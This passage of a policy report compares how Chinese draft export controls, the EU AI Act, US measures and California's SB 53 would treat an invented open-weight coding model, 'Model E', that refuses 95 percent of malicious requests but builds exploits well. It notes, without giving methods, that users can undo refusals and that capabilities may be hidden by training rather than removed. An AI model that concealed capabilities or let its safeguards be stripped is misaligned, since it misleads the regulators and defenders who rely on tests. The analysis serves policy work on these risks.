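The assessment does test refusals. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard for these services, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. But the questions it should refuse mainly concern political, violent and discriminatory content, so a model could pass and still write exploits on request. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes the whole system as an instrument of political control.

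Until October 2026 China had no specific rule on exporting open-weight models, although it could have stopped their release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Chinese legal scholars had been discussing stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the proposal would forbid publishing almost every good coding model.

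On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The proposed bans and licences were still in draft in December, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. The duty applies when a company licenses model weights for use abroad, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Registration isn't a safety test. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and released models openly by October 22.

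The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, and only four had passed the second. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten. Even then, the licence would be little obstacle. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry says it will grant automatic licences to open-source releases and exempt models that are already public.

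A separate part of the draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover technology that meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. These criteria concern capability, so a model might be covered even if it refuses harmful requests. It's unclear whether officials would apply the ban to a general coding model that is good at exploits, or only to software made for attacks.

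Companies appear to have reacted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba released its latest main Qwen model without the weights. The draft rules may not be the only reason. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has spoken publicly about the danger. The reductions in ability will last after release only if the models lack the skills, rather than having been trained not to show them.

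### A model that refuses 95 percent of malicious requests

An invented example, Model E, shows how differently these rules treat the same release. Model E is an open-weight coding model that refuses 95 of 100 malicious requests and builds exploits about as well as GLM-5.3. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 60 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is:

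calculations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover Model E? | Value of the 95% refusal rate | Could it stop the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, as a systemic-risk model | Little, if users can undo the refusals | The Commission can order a withdrawal |
| US testing order | Voluntary | If the developer takes part | Depends on the testers | No |
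| California's SB 53 | In force | No, too little training compute | None | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Probably, if "advanced" includes it | Up to the regulator | Yes, by refusing approval |
| China's model licence | Draft | Only if it ranks in the top ten | Little | Unlikely, since open releases get automatic licences |
| China's malicious-code ban | Draft | Unclear | Probably none | Yes, if officials apply it |

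An American company that published Model E would have no legal duty in the United States to test the model's hacking skills. It could advertise the 95 percent figure and release the weights the same day. In the EU, the company would have to assess the risk properly, and a test like OpenAI's would show how little protection the refusals provide. California's law would apply if Model E had been trained with ten times as much compute, but it would require the company to publish more information about the risks, and would not require it to keep the weights private.

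A government's power to stop a release also depends on where the developer is based. If a Beijing company published Model E, an American approval law could stop American companies from offering it but not the original release. The EU could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model from the European market, which would matter to a company with customers there. Neither the US nor the EU could remove copies from private computers. Only the Chinese government could reliably stop such a release beforehand, and its draft favours open publication in most cases.

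Other governments can still warn defenders quickly. Remler wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model's release. With a 72-hour deadline, defenders would have received the findings on GLM-5.3 from CAISI, the department's AI testing center, 20 days earlier.
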